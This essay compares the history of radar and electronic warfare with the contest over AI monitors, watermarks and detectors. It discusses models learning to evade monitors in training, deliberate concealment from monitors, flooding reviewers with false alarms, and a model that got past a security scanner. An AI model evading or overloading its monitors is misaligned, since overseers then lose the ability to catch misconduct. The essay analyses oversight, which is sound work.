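# What the history of electronic warfare predicts about AI monitors, detectors and watermarks

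## Radar, jamming and the AI tools compared with them

Electronic warfare is the contest over the use of radio waves in war. Armed forces depend on radar and radio to find aircraft, guide weapons and pass orders, and their opponents try to disrupt or exploit those signals. The contest took its modern form in the Second World War and has continued since. *Radar countermeasures*, an overview from the engineering association IEEE, describes a "persistent cycle" in which new ways of defeating radar lead to better radar, which leads to new ways of defeating it.

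Developers of artificial intelligence face roughly the same problem as radar operators. They build tools to monitor AI systems and to recognise what those systems have produced, and some people, and perhaps some AI systems, work to defeat those tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "cat and mouse" for a related contest, in which developers patch a model against harmful requests and attackers look for new ones that get through. In such contests, one side may pull so far ahead that the other mostly gives up, or both may keep spending without either gaining a lasting advantage. Electronic warfare offers more than eighty years of evidence about how these contests turn out, while the AI tools offer only a few years, which is the reason to compare them.

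### Radar and the ways of spoiling it

A radar transmits a short pulse of radio energy, then listens for an echo. If the pulse strikes an aircraft, a small part of it bounces back. The distance to the aircraft is the delay multiplied by the speed of light, then halved because the pulse travels out and back. An echo that returns after 12.35 microseconds comes from one nautical mile away. The antenna concentrates the energy in a beam and sweeps it around like a searchlight, so the direction of the beam gives the direction of the aircraft. The Type 7, a British wartime radar that controllers used to direct fighters, sent out 300 or 500 pulses a second. At the faster rate, an echo from up to about 160 nautical miles away returns before the next pulse goes out, and an echo from farther away arrives after it.

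The echo is faint and mixed with the random noise present in every receiver. The radar or its operator therefore needs a cut-off for how strong a signal must be to count as an aircraft. Engineers call this cut-off the detection threshold.

In noise jamming, a transmitter on an aircraft or on the ground floods the radar's frequency with meaningless energy until the receiver can no longer pick out the real echoes. The aircraft still reflects as much of the radar's signal as before.

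Jammers can also produce false echoes. *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025) describes devices that store a radar's pulse in digital memory and transmit a slightly altered copy. If the device delays the copy by 12.35 microseconds, the aircraft appears one nautical mile further away than it is. Noise jamming at least shows the operator that something is wrong, but a good false echo looks like an ordinary reading.

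Chaff produces false echoes too, but it needs no transmitter. Aircraft drop clouds of thin metal strips that reflect radar energy, and the radar screen fills with echoes that don't come from aircraft. The British, who called it Window, first used it in a raid on Hamburg on the night of 24–25 July 1943.

All three are countermeasures, actions that one party takes to make another's sensor or signal less useful. A counter-countermeasure is a change to the sensor or signal that restores its usefulness. A radar can avoid a jammer tuned to one frequency by moving to another, and modern radars do so from pulse to pulse. Chaff slows almost to the speed of the wind soon after it leaves the aircraft, so a radar that measures speed by the frequency shift in the echo can discard the slow returns and keep the fast ones. An antenna made of many small elements can reduce its sensitivity in the direction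 of the jammer while still receiving signals from elsewhere. Some missiles fly towards the source of the jamming, which makes it hard to decide whether to switch a jammer on.

A radar can also overcome jamming by brute force. As a jamming aircraft approaches, its echo strengthens faster than its jamming does, and at some distance, called the burn-through range, the radar can detect the echo despite the jamming. Bronk notes that this range varies with the relative power of the radar and the jammer and the alignment of their antennas, so both sides can work to change it.

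### Three AI tools and their counterparts

A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that reads an AI agent's actions, reasoning or internal activity and flags misconduct. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running programs or using websites. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads an agent's whole run instead of judging one action at a time, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the alarm was false. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. From bottom to top, the layers are probes of the model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, agents and automated procedures that investigate, and a human response.

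Radar is the nearest counterpart to an AI monitor. Both search mostly innocent material for something that may be hiding, and both must raise the alarm in time for someone to act. But a radar supplies its own energy and measures what comes back. Designers can shape an aircraft to reflect less, at some expense, but a pilot cannot make it stop reflecting. Much of what a monitor reads is text that the agent itself writes, including its chain of thought (the working a model writes out on the way to an answer), and training can change that text. Probes of internal activity are arguably closer to a radar echo, since the agent does not compose that activity for a reader, although Bengio and colleagues judge that current methods of this kind are not yet reliable.

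A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer plants in AI output so that a holder of the key can recognise it. In text, it is usually a bias in word choice too slight for a reader to notice. The radio counterpart is a transmission that has to reach a friendly receiver through interference. Sender and receiver agree beforehand on what the signal will look like, and an opponent tries to garble it. An opponent can garble a watermark by editing, paraphrasing or otherwise altering the content. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks as well as remove them. The radio equivalent of a forged watermark is a false beacon.

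The remaining tool, the detector, uses traces that nobody planted to judge whether text, images or audio came from an AI. It resembles passive interception, in which an aircraft or ground station transmits nothing and only listens for others' emissions. A fighter's radar pulses, for example, can reveal its presence to anyone listening. Bronk explains that analysts pick such emissions out of a crowded spectrum, identify them and add them to a library of known radars, and that they must update the entry when a familiar radar transmits in an unfamiliar way. A detector similarly depends on samples of what AI models have written so far, and a new model's output may not share the same patterns. The other party can counter interception by emitting less, which is why pilots of stealth aircraft such as the F-35 have to ration their use of radar. Similarly, a tool can reword AI text to remove its typical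 patterns.

The pairings differ in how much of the signal the searching party controls. A developer designs the whole watermark. A radar's owner designs the pulse but doesn't control the target that reflects it. Anyone who relies on interception or a detector has to work with whatever the other party leaves behind. This difference alone suggests that detectors will have the most difficulty of the three, though several other factors also affect who wins these contests.

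### Why "defender" is the wrong word

In electronic warfare, the usual security terms "attacker" and "defender" do not indicate which side is sensing and which is jamming. Over Germany, the air defence used radar to detect attacking bombers, which jammed it. Over Britain in 1940, German bombers followed radio beams to their targets, and the defenders jammed the beams. A lesson about "the defender" drawn from one campaign would therefore apply to the attacker in the other.

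The same problem arises with AI. A university runs a detector to defend its examinations, but a student whom the detector wrongly flags also has a degree to defend.

Two other terms avoid this. The sensing side is trying to detect or track something, like an air defence with radar, a developer with a monitor, or a bomber crew using a beam to find a city. The evading side is trying not to be detected or tracked, like a bomber force under radar, the people of a city that bombers are looking for, or someone passing off AI text as their own. Neither term implies that a side is in the right. The roles can change, and a party can hold both at once. A fighter pilot who switches on a radar to look for other aircraft is on the sensing side of one contest and the evading side of another.

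### What "evasive AI" can mean

When bombers try to evade radar, it is clear who is evading. With AI, people describe three situations as evasion, and these call for different remedies.

In the most common case, a person uses AI and hides it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports on an experiment at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, where organisers assigned reviewers to one of two policies. One banned AI language models and the other allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one use that it disallowed. Only 1,486 of some 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true shares could be noticeably higher or lower. Disguising AI text is also a business. According to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), one company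 that sells rewording of AI text offers a refund if a detector catches the result, and advertised more than 22 million users as of March 2026. It also advertises a detector. In all these cases, people are evading detection, not the model.

A second situation arises in training, when developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score. If the score rises when a model finishes the task and falls when a monitor flags misconduct, a model that misbehaves in ways the monitor misses scores as well as one that behaves properly. Bengio and colleagues warn that models trained to produce a harmless-looking chain of thought can learn misleading behaviour instead. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the model, just as natural selection gave some tiger moths the ability to jam the sonar of the bats that hunt them.

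The third is deliberate concealment, where a model uses information about the monitor to choose actions that escape it. A missed alarm is weak evidence for this, because a monitor can miss things for many reasons. Better evidence would show that the model's behavior changes with what it has learned about who is watching. Getting around a safeguard does not by itself show concealment either. In one incident that OpenAI describes, a model found a way past a security scanner and stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was doing so. This was serious, but the model hid nothing from the people overseeing it.

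Trained evasion and deliberate concealment may overlap, since training that rewards undetected misconduct might also produce a model that plans to misbehave undetected. Watermarks and detectors mostly have to deal with people trying to evade them, while a monitor of AI agents has to allow for people, trained evasion and deliberate concealment.

### Hit rates and false alarms

Two rates describe how well any sensor copes with evasion. The hit rate is the share of real targets that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both. A hit rate therefore means little on its own, since a sensor that flags everything scores 100%. Careful tests fix one rate and report the other. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), a study of tools that reword AI text, sets its detectors' thresholds so that they flag 5% of human writing,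 then measures their hit rates.

When real targets are rare, even a sensor with a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If 100 of a million transcripts of AI agents at work contain misconduct, a monitor with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% will flag 95 of those 100, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one in 106 of its alarms will be real.

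In general, if *p* is the share of cases that are bad, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is one in ten thousand, the main way to raise that share is to lower *f*. Raising the hit rate to 100% would add only five true alarms. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%. If misconduct were common, with 100,000 bad transcripts in the million, more than nine in ten of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

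This arithmetic is one argument for reviewing in layers. If a second reviewer with the same two rates checks the 10,094 alarms, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, few enough for people to read in a day or two. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If both are AI models with similar training, the transcripts that fool one may well fool the other, so the second review would help less.

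Noise jamming lowers a radar's hit rate, while chaff leaves the bomber's echo intact and multiplies the false alarms around it. An evading side could use the equivalent of chaff against the monitor in the example without lowering its 95% hit rate. Submitting another 10,000 harmless transcripts that trigger the monitor would halve the time reviewers have for each alarm.

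## What makes a contest stable or escalating

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe a contest at one moment. To tell whether it is settling or escalating, an observer needs those rates over months or years, along with a record of what each side spent, because spending can rise while the rates stay the same. A bomber force, for example, may lose the same share of its aircraft in the last year of a war as in the first, yet need far more jammers and escorts to keep losses at that level.

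### Four patterns

Effort is what the two sides put in, such as money, aircraft, computing power and people's time. The outcome is how far each side gets what it wants, such as the share of bombers that reach their targets or the share of misconduct that a monitor catches.

In a settlement, effort and outcome both stop changing much because neither side expects another step to be worthwhile. The effort can still be high, and two air forces could jam each other just as heavily every night for years.

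In an oscillation, the outcome swings as the lead passes back and forth. Stillion and Clark's *Succeeding in 21st Century Battle Network Competitions* traces several swings in the Bay of Biscay, which German submarines based in France had to cross to reach the Atlantic. Allied aircraft began finding surfaced submarines by radar, so the Germans fitted a receiver that detected the radar's pulses and gave crews time to dive. The Allies then switched to a shorter wavelength that the receiver could not detect, and the Germans eventually built a receiver for that too.

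Effort can also rise while the outcome stays the same. Suppose an air force sends 100 aircraft on each raid. At first, 80 carry bombs, 20 protect them, and the air defence shoots down two. Some years later, 40 carry bombs, 60 protect them, and the defence still shoots down two. The loss rate is 2% both times, but the air force now flies 2.5 aircraft for every one that carries bombs, up from 1.25. The contest would look stable to anyone who tracked only losses. These numbers are invented but realistic. *Winning the Airwaves* (Clark and Gunzinger, 2017) reports that towards the end of the Vietnam War, half to three quarters of the aircraft in American strike packages were there to suppress air defences, while losses ran at about 2%.

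Finally, a regime shift is a change in the kind of sensing or evasion, rather than an improvement within one kind. A jammer hides an aircraft's echo in noise, while a stealth aircraft returns very little echo. After the shift, much of what the other side built for the old contest loses its value, and a new contest starts.

Whether a contest looks stable or escalating depends partly on how long an observer watches. Six-month swings average out over five years, so the contest can look settled. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts a related distinction that the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs made in 1979. A fox chasing a rabbit is a race, and so is the evolution of faster foxes and faster rabbits, but the two run on different timescales. Similarly, an essay that slips past a detector is like a single chase, while a new version of the software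 that disguised it is a step in the longer race.

### Richardson's equations

The best-known model of escalation comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. He considered two rival powers with levels of arms *x* and *y*:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

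The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first power's arms grow. The term *ky* is its reaction to the rival's arms, and *k* measures how strongly it reacts. The term −*ax* is what Richardson called fatigue, the slowing effect of the burden of the arms it already has. The constant *g* is grievance, a push to arm that exists even if the rival has no weapons. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with *l*, *b* and *h* in place of *k*, *a* and *g*.

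Arms levels stop changing when both rates are zero. Solving the two equations together gives

*x* = (*bg* + *kh*) / (*ab* − *kl*) and *y* = (*ah* + *lg*) / (*ab* − *kl*).

Whether the powers stay at these levels is a separate question. Suppose some event pushes them away by amounts *u* and *v*. The grievances cancel, which leaves d*u*/d*t* = *kv* − *au* and d*v*/d*t* = *lu* − *bv*. These equations have solutions that grow or shrink in proportion to e^(*λt*), provided that (*λ* + *a*)(*λ* + *b*) = *kl*, or

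*λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0.

The two roots add up to −(*a* + *b*), which is negative, and their product is *ab* − *kl*. If the product of the two brakes, *ab*, exceeds the product of the two reactions, *kl*, both roots are negative and the disturbance dies away, so the race is stable. If *kl* exceeds *ab*, one root is positive and the disturbance grows.

In this example, *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* all equal 1. With mild reactions, *k* = *l* = 0.5, the product *kl* is 0.25, which is below 1, and the powers settle at *x* = *y* = 1.5/0.75 = 2. Starting from zero, each reaches 1.99 after ten units of time. With *k* = *l* = 1.2, *kl* is 1.44 and both powers grow without limit. The formula then gives a balance point of −5, but a stock of weapons can't be negative. Starting from zero, each power reaches about 32 after ten units of time and about 268 after twenty.

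Effort can run away while the outcome stays stable. In the runaway case, the two powers remain equal. If the result of a battle depends on the ratio of their arms, they are as evenly matched with 268 each as they were with 32, so neither has gained from the buildup. If one power had started with more, the ratio would still have moved towards 1 as both totals grew.

The equations also apply when the two sides hold different kinds of weapons. Smith mentions the old race between castle design and siege equipment, and a race between radars and jammers is similar. Measuring *x* in different units multiplies *k* and divides *l* by the same factor, so *kl* and the stability condition stay the same.

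However, the equations include each side's arms but not the outcome of the contest, so a further assumption has to link the two, as the ratio did above. They also assume that neither side runs out of money or looks ahead. Richardson himself described them as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations cannot produce oscillations either. Both roots are real as long as both reactions are positive, so a disturbance fades or grows without repeated swings. The see-saw in the Bay of Biscay depended on sudden inventions and late replies, which the equations leave out.

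They also cover only two parties. Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them is stable. Suppose each has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them settle, because the product of their reaction strengths, 0.36, is less than the product of their fatigues, 1. With three, each reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race escalates without limit. AI text also involves at least three parties, the companies that train models, those that sell detectors and those that sell rewording tools, although they do not all react to one another as rivals.

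The evidence for the model is weak. Richardson took the growth in military spending by the two European alliances between 1908 and 1914 as support, but pressures inside each country could have caused the same growth. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of stable equations of this kind in spending data. The model fitted India and Pakistan better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers, a change that fixed coefficients cannot describe.

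### When both sides count the cost

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a contest in which the parties do stop to think. An attacker and a defender invest in AI for breaking into computer systems and for stopping break-ins. The attacker corresponds roughly to the evading side and the defender to the sensing side. Let *E* and *S* be their investments and *q* the probability of a breach. Bono's "arms race ratio" compares what one more unit does for each:

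*R* = (rise in *q* per extra unit of *E*) / (fall in *q* per extra unit of *S*).

Below 1, the next unit does more for the sensing side. Above 1, it does more for the evading side.

To calculate *R*, Bono assumes a particular form for the breach probability. In slightly condensed notation, the odds of a breach, *q*/(1 − *q*), equal the starting odds multiplied by *H*/(1 + *WS*). *H* is the boost that AI gives to attacks, which rises with *E* but by less and less. *W* is the worth of a unit of sensing, which falls as *E* rises because the attacker learns to get around whatever the defender has installed. The ratio then has two parts:

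*R* = *H*′(1 + *WS*)/(*HW*) + |*W*′|*S*/*W*,

where the primes mean rates of change with *E*. The first part comes from stronger attacks and the second from spoiled sensors. Both increase with *S*. The more the sensing side has installed, the more there is to spoil, and the less its own next unit adds.

Suppose the evading side has invested nothing yet, *H* = 1 and *W* = 1, and its first unit would raise *H* at a rate of 0.5 and lower *W* at the same rate. Then *R* = 0.5 + *S*. The sensing side starts with a clear advantage at the margin, *R* = 0.5, and loses it once it has invested half a unit. But if the breach probability started at 50%, that half unit has cut it to 40%. *R* describes the effect of the next unit, not which side is ahead. It also ignores price, and a unit might cost one side ten times what it costs the other.

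Bono also shows that under certain conditions the contest has a single balance point and reaches it wherever it starts. Each side must know the stakes and move gradually towards its best reply to the other. The evading side must not be able to erode the sensors too quickly, since exponential erosion, for example, can create several balance points. If erosion is slight, the attacker finds AI unprofitable and gives it up. If it is severe, both sides keep investing heavily in what Bono calls a "costly steady state", which both would probably like to escape.

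The number of routes open to the evading side also matters. If the sensing side must divide a fixed signal-processing capacity among *N* routes, the starting value of *R* is the single-route value multiplied by *N*/(1 + *γ*(*N* − 1)). The parameter *γ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a warning on one route helps on the others. If *R* is 0.5 for one route, it is 5 for ten routes with no sharing, about 0.9 when *γ* is 0.5, and 0.5 with full sharing. Ten sensors can therefore be a losing investment if they are separate but not if they are connected. Bono fits none of this to data, and the calculation assumes that sharing takes no resources.

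In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a contest whose result depends on where it starts. Like Richardson, they use linked equations for two sides, but one tracks the attacker's capability and the other tracks prevention, meaning the removal of dangerous powers from a system. A dividing line separates starting points where prevention contains the attacker from those that lead to a runaway. Two contests with identical coefficients can therefore end differently because one defender began late.

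Nagaraj and Lee also model the cost of keeping up with an attacker. If detection has to grow in step with the attacker's capability, which increases at a rate *g*, and the defender discounts future costs at a rate *r*, the total cost is proportional to 1/(*r* − *g*). With *r* at 10% a year, a rise in *g* from 5% to 9% makes detection five times as expensive. Revoking a credential that the attacker needs costs the same at either growth rate. This comparison relies on the assumption that detection must grow in proportion to capability. Radar history offers some evidence on that assumption, because the cost of restoring a sensor depended heavily on the physics of the countermeasure.

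### Phases and first movers

None of these equations includes an invention that makes the old sensors obsolete. Clark and Gunzinger, analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research institute in Washington, built their history around such changes, dividing military competition in the electromagnetic spectrum into three phases.

In the first phase, from the First World War, armies used radios and their opponents mostly listened. Early sets could not be tuned finely, so jamming the enemy usually meant jamming one's own side too, and soldiers on foot moved slowly enough to leave time to act on an intercepted message. The Second World War brought active countermeasures. Aircraft could now carry radars and jammers, and bombers moved too fast for a defender to gain much from just locating their transmissions, so disruption became more attractive. The phase that began with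 American work on stealth in the 1970s favours aircraft that return little echo, sensors that only receive, and transmissions too weak or too well disguised for an enemy to notice.

Clark and Gunzinger argue that improvements within a phase bring temporary advantages, while moving to the next phase before a rival brings more lasting ones. Most of their study urges the US Defense Department to buy low-power and passive equipment, and they use the history to show that such a move brings an advantage. That history draws on Stillion and Clark's *What It Takes to Win* (2015), which was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had developed the first acknowledged American stealth aircraft. The thesis may still be right, but this background is a reason to look for counterexamples.

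Stealth fits this pattern. By the early 1970s American air forces were devoting more and more aircraft to protection and still taking losses they could not sustain for long. The F-117 stealth attack aircraft then flew successfully against Iraq in 1991, and Serbian forces did not shoot one down until 1999. Clark and Gunzinger say the probable reason for the loss was that the aircraft's radar signature was larger from the side and at the low frequencies that early-warning radars use. The advantage may have lasted so long partly because the Soviet Union, the rival with the most reason and means to defeat stealth, collapsed in 1991. The United States then stopped production of the B-2 stealth bomber at 21 aircraft. Nobody knows how long the lead would have lasted against a fully funded Soviet response.

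*Knickebein*, one of the radio-beam systems that guided German bombers over Britain in 1940, is an exception. Germany was the first to have this new way of finding a city in the dark, but Britain was transmitting false signals, code-named Aspirin, within the same year.

Clark and Gunzinger describe radio navigation as one of the things that started the phase of active countermeasures. This weakens a possible defence of the thesis, that *Knickebein* was one device in that phase and not a phase of its own. Analysts also have no agreed test for what counts as a new phase. Clark and Gunzinger treat a switch from one radar wavelength to another as an improvement within a phase, while Stillion and Clark's briefing calls a similar switch a "jump". If analysts call a change a new phase only after its advantage has lasted, the thesis is true by definition.

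However, the briefing also finds that whoever moved last in the exchange of jamming and counter-jamming had a large advantage. It advises waiting to use a new system until it is available in large numbers, because enemies recover equipment from aircraft they shoot down. Being first with only a few sets may mainly give the other side a sample to study. The Germans had an example of H2S, a British radar for mapping the ground from a bomber, after its second use in combat.

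### Which figures show the pattern

Four quantities help to identify the pattern. The first is the loss rate, the share of attempts in which the evading side loses what it sent. The equivalent for a detector is its hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Small rates matter when attempts repeat. A force that loses 2% of its aircraft on each mission, without replacements, loses about a quarter of them in 15 missions.

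Cost per success is everything a side spends, including on failures, divided by the number of times it achieves its aim. In the invented raids above, the number of aircraft flown for each one that bombed doubled while the loss rate stayed the same. For someone disguising AI text, cost per success would include subscription fees and the hours spent correcting sentences the tool mangled.

Virtual attrition is the capacity that the evading side must divert to protecting itself, even when the sensing side destroys or catches nothing. In the invented raids, it rose from 20 aircraft in every hundred to 60. Warning receivers saved German submarines from attack in the Bay of Biscay, but a submarine that dived at every warning crossed more slowly and had less time left to hunt in the Atlantic. Clark notes in *"Virtual Attrition" and Victory in Maritime Warfare* that shipping losses grew only modestly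 as the number of submarines on patrol rose from under a dozen to more than 100. A monitor of AI agents could have a similar effect if an agent had to break forbidden work into slow, harmless-looking steps to get past it. The hours that reviewers lose to false alarms are the sensing side's loss and need a separate count.

Adaptation lag is the time from a measure's first use until an effective countermeasure is in service. GEE, which let British bomber crews work out their position from radio signals sent from home, took 21 months to develop and entered service in March 1942. By Stillion and Clark's count, the Germans took 82 days to identify it and another 67 to field jammers, and GEE was useless over Germany by day 267. The lag was about five months if it ends with the first jammer, or nearly nine if it ends when the jamming worked. The longer figure is the better measure because an ineffective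 countermeasure doesn't end the other side's advantage.

Together these quantities separate patterns that any one of them would confuse:

| Pattern | Loss rate or hit rate | Cost per success and virtual attrition | Adaptation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | Steady | Steady | Matters little, as new measures are rare |
| Oscillation | Swings | Swing with the lead | Long enough for each measure to pay off first |
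| Rising effort, unchanged outcome | Steady | Rise for at least one side | Short, so that no lead lasts |
| Regime shift | Changes abruptly | Fall for the side that moved | Long, because old answers no longer apply |

Real contests will not fit the rows exactly, and a sudden change in the loss rate may turn out to be another swing rather than a regime shift. Stillion and Clark suggest an earlier sign of a shift. When the evading side needs more and more support aircraft for each one that attacks, it probably needs a new approach. This is plausible but rests mainly on the American experience over Vietnam. An air force in that position might instead accept the expense or stop flying the missions.

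## Bomber losses over Germany, 1940 to 1945

The British night bombing of Germany is probably the best-measured contest between radar and its countermeasures. RAF Bomber Command, the British heavy-bomber force, recorded how many aircraft left on each raid and how many failed to return. Its crews faced the same opponent for five years, and both sides introduced new equipment every few months.

A crew's first tour normally ran to 30 operations. With losses of 1.5% a raid, about 64% of crews would complete the tour. At 5%, about 21% would, and at 7%, only 11%. *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by the RAF officer O'Dell, cites wartime studies that found losses of 5% over three months reduced a force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level, and losses of 7% made it ineffective.

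### Searchlights, boxes and airborne radar

Bomber Command switched to night raids in April 1940 because it had lost up to half the aircraft it sent on daylight attacks against German naval targets. Darkness protected the bombers, and average losses stayed under 2% from June 1940 to February 1941. But darkness also hid the targets. On moonless nights in the summer of 1941, fewer than 7% of crews came within five miles of their target.

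The German air force had two useful ground radars. Freya could detect aircraft about 75 miles away but could not measure their height. Würzburg reached only about 25 miles but gave an accurate position and height. From October 1940, German crews used Würzburgs to aim large searchlights at bombers, and smaller lights then converged on the same bomber for guns and fighters to attack. By October 1941, according to O'Dell, the Germans had shot down about 325 bombers with the help of searchlights and only about 50 by guiding fighters with radar alone. Average bomber losses rose to 3.5% between July and November 1941.

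Josef Kammhuber, who commanded the German night fighters, then built a system called Himmelbett ("four-poster bed") that could work without searchlights. He divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, a Freya radar gave early warning, then one Würzburg radar tracked a single bomber while another tracked a German fighter. Staff projected both positions onto a map table as spots of light, and a controller watched them and directed the pilot by radio until he could see the bomber. Pilots still had difficulty finding the bomber in the dark at the end of the approach until February 1942, when fighters began to carry their own small radar, Lichtenstein.

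Bomber Command's average loss rate rose from 2.5% over the winter to 3.7% between February and May 1942, then to about 5% from June. O'Dell attributes the increase mainly to radar, but also partly to clear summer nights.

Himmelbett's weakness was that each box could handle only one interception at a time. An interception occupied both Würzburgs and the controller until the fighter had attacked or lost its target, so any other bomber crossing the box in the meantime was fairly safe. If an interception took ten minutes and 1,000 bombers crossed ten boxes over seven hours, the controllers could attempt 420 interceptions, enough to threaten 42% of the force. If all 1,000 flew through one box in two and a half hours, its controller could attempt only 15, enough to threaten 1.5%. These figures are invented, and a real route crossed several boxes in succession, but they show why bombers were safer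 in a crowd. A fixed number of people reviewing an AI monitor's alarms would have the same weakness.

British planners tried to overload the German defences in a raid on Cologne on 30 May 1942. The GEE navigation aid helped crews keep to a common route and timetable, so three waves could attack within 150 minutes. Earlier raids had lasted more than seven hours. The first wave lost 4.8% of its aircraft, the second 4.1% and the third 1.9%. This decline is consistent with the defences becoming overloaded, although the waves may also have differed in aircraft type and crew experience.

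This formation, the bomber stream, did not keep losses down for long. The Germans added radars and fighters, and losses between August and December averaged 4.5%. In December the British began jamming. A transmitter called Mandrel broadcast noise on Freya's frequencies, and Tinsel broadcast the roar of a bomber's own engine on the channels that German controllers used. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, part of an official history of the Canadian air force, notes that the Germans easily overcame Tinsel by transmitting at higher power.

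Early in 1943 Bomber Command also gave its crews two warning devices, and neither reduced losses. Monica, a radar in the tail, beeped when an aircraft approached from behind, but in the crowded stream that overloaded the German controllers, this was usually another bomber. Boozer detected German radar transmissions, which were now so common that it gave warnings almost constantly.

By June 1943 losses on major raids had reached 5.4%, according to the Government of Canada's *The Bomber War*. That month No. 5 Group, which flew Lancasters, lost 3.8% of the aircraft it sent out at night, while the Canadian No. 6 Group, which flew Halifaxes and Wellingtons, lost 7.1% against the same radars. *The Bomber War* attributes the Canadian losses mainly to inexperience, and adds that Halifax crews ran a greater risk than Lancaster crews. A change of one or two percentage points in the overall loss rate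 may therefore reflect a different mix of crews or aircraft rather than a new device.

### Hamburg, July 1943

Window, the British version of chaff, depended on the length of its strips. A radio wave drives an electric current back and forth along a metal strip, which makes the strip emit radio waves too. The effect is strongest when the strip is about half the wavelength. Würzburg used a wavelength of 53.5 cm, half of which is just under 27 cm. Lichtenstein used 61 cm, close enough for the same strips to disrupt it too. Jack Furner, a bomber navigator, wrote in the journal of the Royal Air Force Historical Society (2003) that 2,000 strips looked like a heavy bomber to a Würzburg operator. Each crew dropped one bundle a minute.

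Both sides had known about chaff for some time but had not used it, because each feared that the other would copy it. On the night of 24–25 July 1943, some 746 bombers on their way to Hamburg released 92 million strips of it, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. At that ratio, a fighter sent to a random echo would have found a real bomber about one time in 15.

Searchlights, guns and fighter control all depended on Würzburgs, so Window disrupted all three. Bomber crews saw searchlights wandering. German gunners stopped aiming at individual aircraft and fired into a general area. British radio operators heard the German controllers become confused and frightened. Bomber Command had suspended Tinsel that night to judge the effect of Window.

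Bomber Command lost 12 aircraft, or 1.5%, on its first raid with Window. It had lost 7.2% in a raid on Hamburg in similar weather in July 1942, but comparing against that single raid slightly overstates Window's effect. Furner puts the average loss rate just before Window at about 5%, and at that rate Bomber Command would have lost nearly 40 aircraft. The drop from nearly 40 to 12 is still much too large to attribute to luck.

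Three more raids on Hamburg followed within ten days, with losses of 2.2%, 3.6% and 4.1%. The increase from 12 aircraft lost in the first raid to 17 in the second could easily have been chance, but the increase to 27 in the third probably was not. The last raid ran into a large thunderstorm, so its losses are a poor measure of how far the defences had recovered.

### The German recovery

Window made it very hard to guide one fighter to one bomber, but the strips also marked the route of the whole stream. German controllers largely gave up individual interceptions and broadcast a running commentary on where the stream was and where it was going. Any fighter pilot within reach could join the stream and look for bombers by eye or with onboard radar.

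The Germans had part of this response ready before Hamburg. In early July, Major Hajo Herrmann was experimenting with single-engined fighters that carried no radar. In this method, called Wild Boar, pilots waited over the target and attacked bombers they could see against the fires and searchlights. Many of the fighters crashed when landing at night because they lacked suitable instruments. A second method, Tame Boar, used twin-engined fighters to attack the bomber stream along its whole route.

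On 17–18 August, 24 days after Window's first use, Bomber Command lost about 7% of the aircraft it sent on a moonlit raid against the rocket-research station at Peenemünde. At the end of the month it lost 47 of 622 aircraft, or 7.6%, in a raid on Berlin. Three nights later Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, sent a force almost entirely of Lancasters, his best heavy bombers, and still lost 6.3% of them.

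The commentary was a radio signal, so the British began jamming it. Some Lancasters carried German-speaking operators who searched for the controllers' frequencies. When the Germans used a forces' music station instead, with waltzes meaning Munich and jazz meaning Berlin, the British jammed that too. From October a station in England, code-named Corona, gave false orders in German. On its first night, during a raid on Kassel, a German controller lost his temper and began to curse, and the Corona speaker announced that the Englishman was now swearing. According to the Government of Canada history, the controller replied, "It is not the Englishman who is swearing, it is me." The deception lasted only until bombs began to fall and the Germans identified Kassel as the target. Bomber Command lost 43 of 569 aircraft, again 7.6%.

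The value of such tricks was already in dispute. A small raid on Stuttgart on 7–8 October lost only 1.2% of its bombers, which O'Dell credits to the first use of the airborne commentary jammers together with a diversionary raid. R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, had the simpler explanation that when a small force attacked quickly, most of its bombers left before the fighters arrived, whatever had delayed them. Small raids on Hagen and Munich that month lost 0.8% and 2.7%, while raids by 500 or more aircraft on one target averaged about 5%. All three small raids used only Lancasters, which tended to survive better anyway, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation because the Lancasters sent to Berlin in September did not have such low losses.

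Larger bomber streams had once lost a smaller share of their aircraft, because each German box could handle only a few interceptions at once. If Jones was right, the new German methods reversed this. Fighters now roamed inside the stream, and a larger force took longer to pass, which gave them more time to attack. Harris kept sending large forces because he wanted to destroy each target in as few raids as possible.

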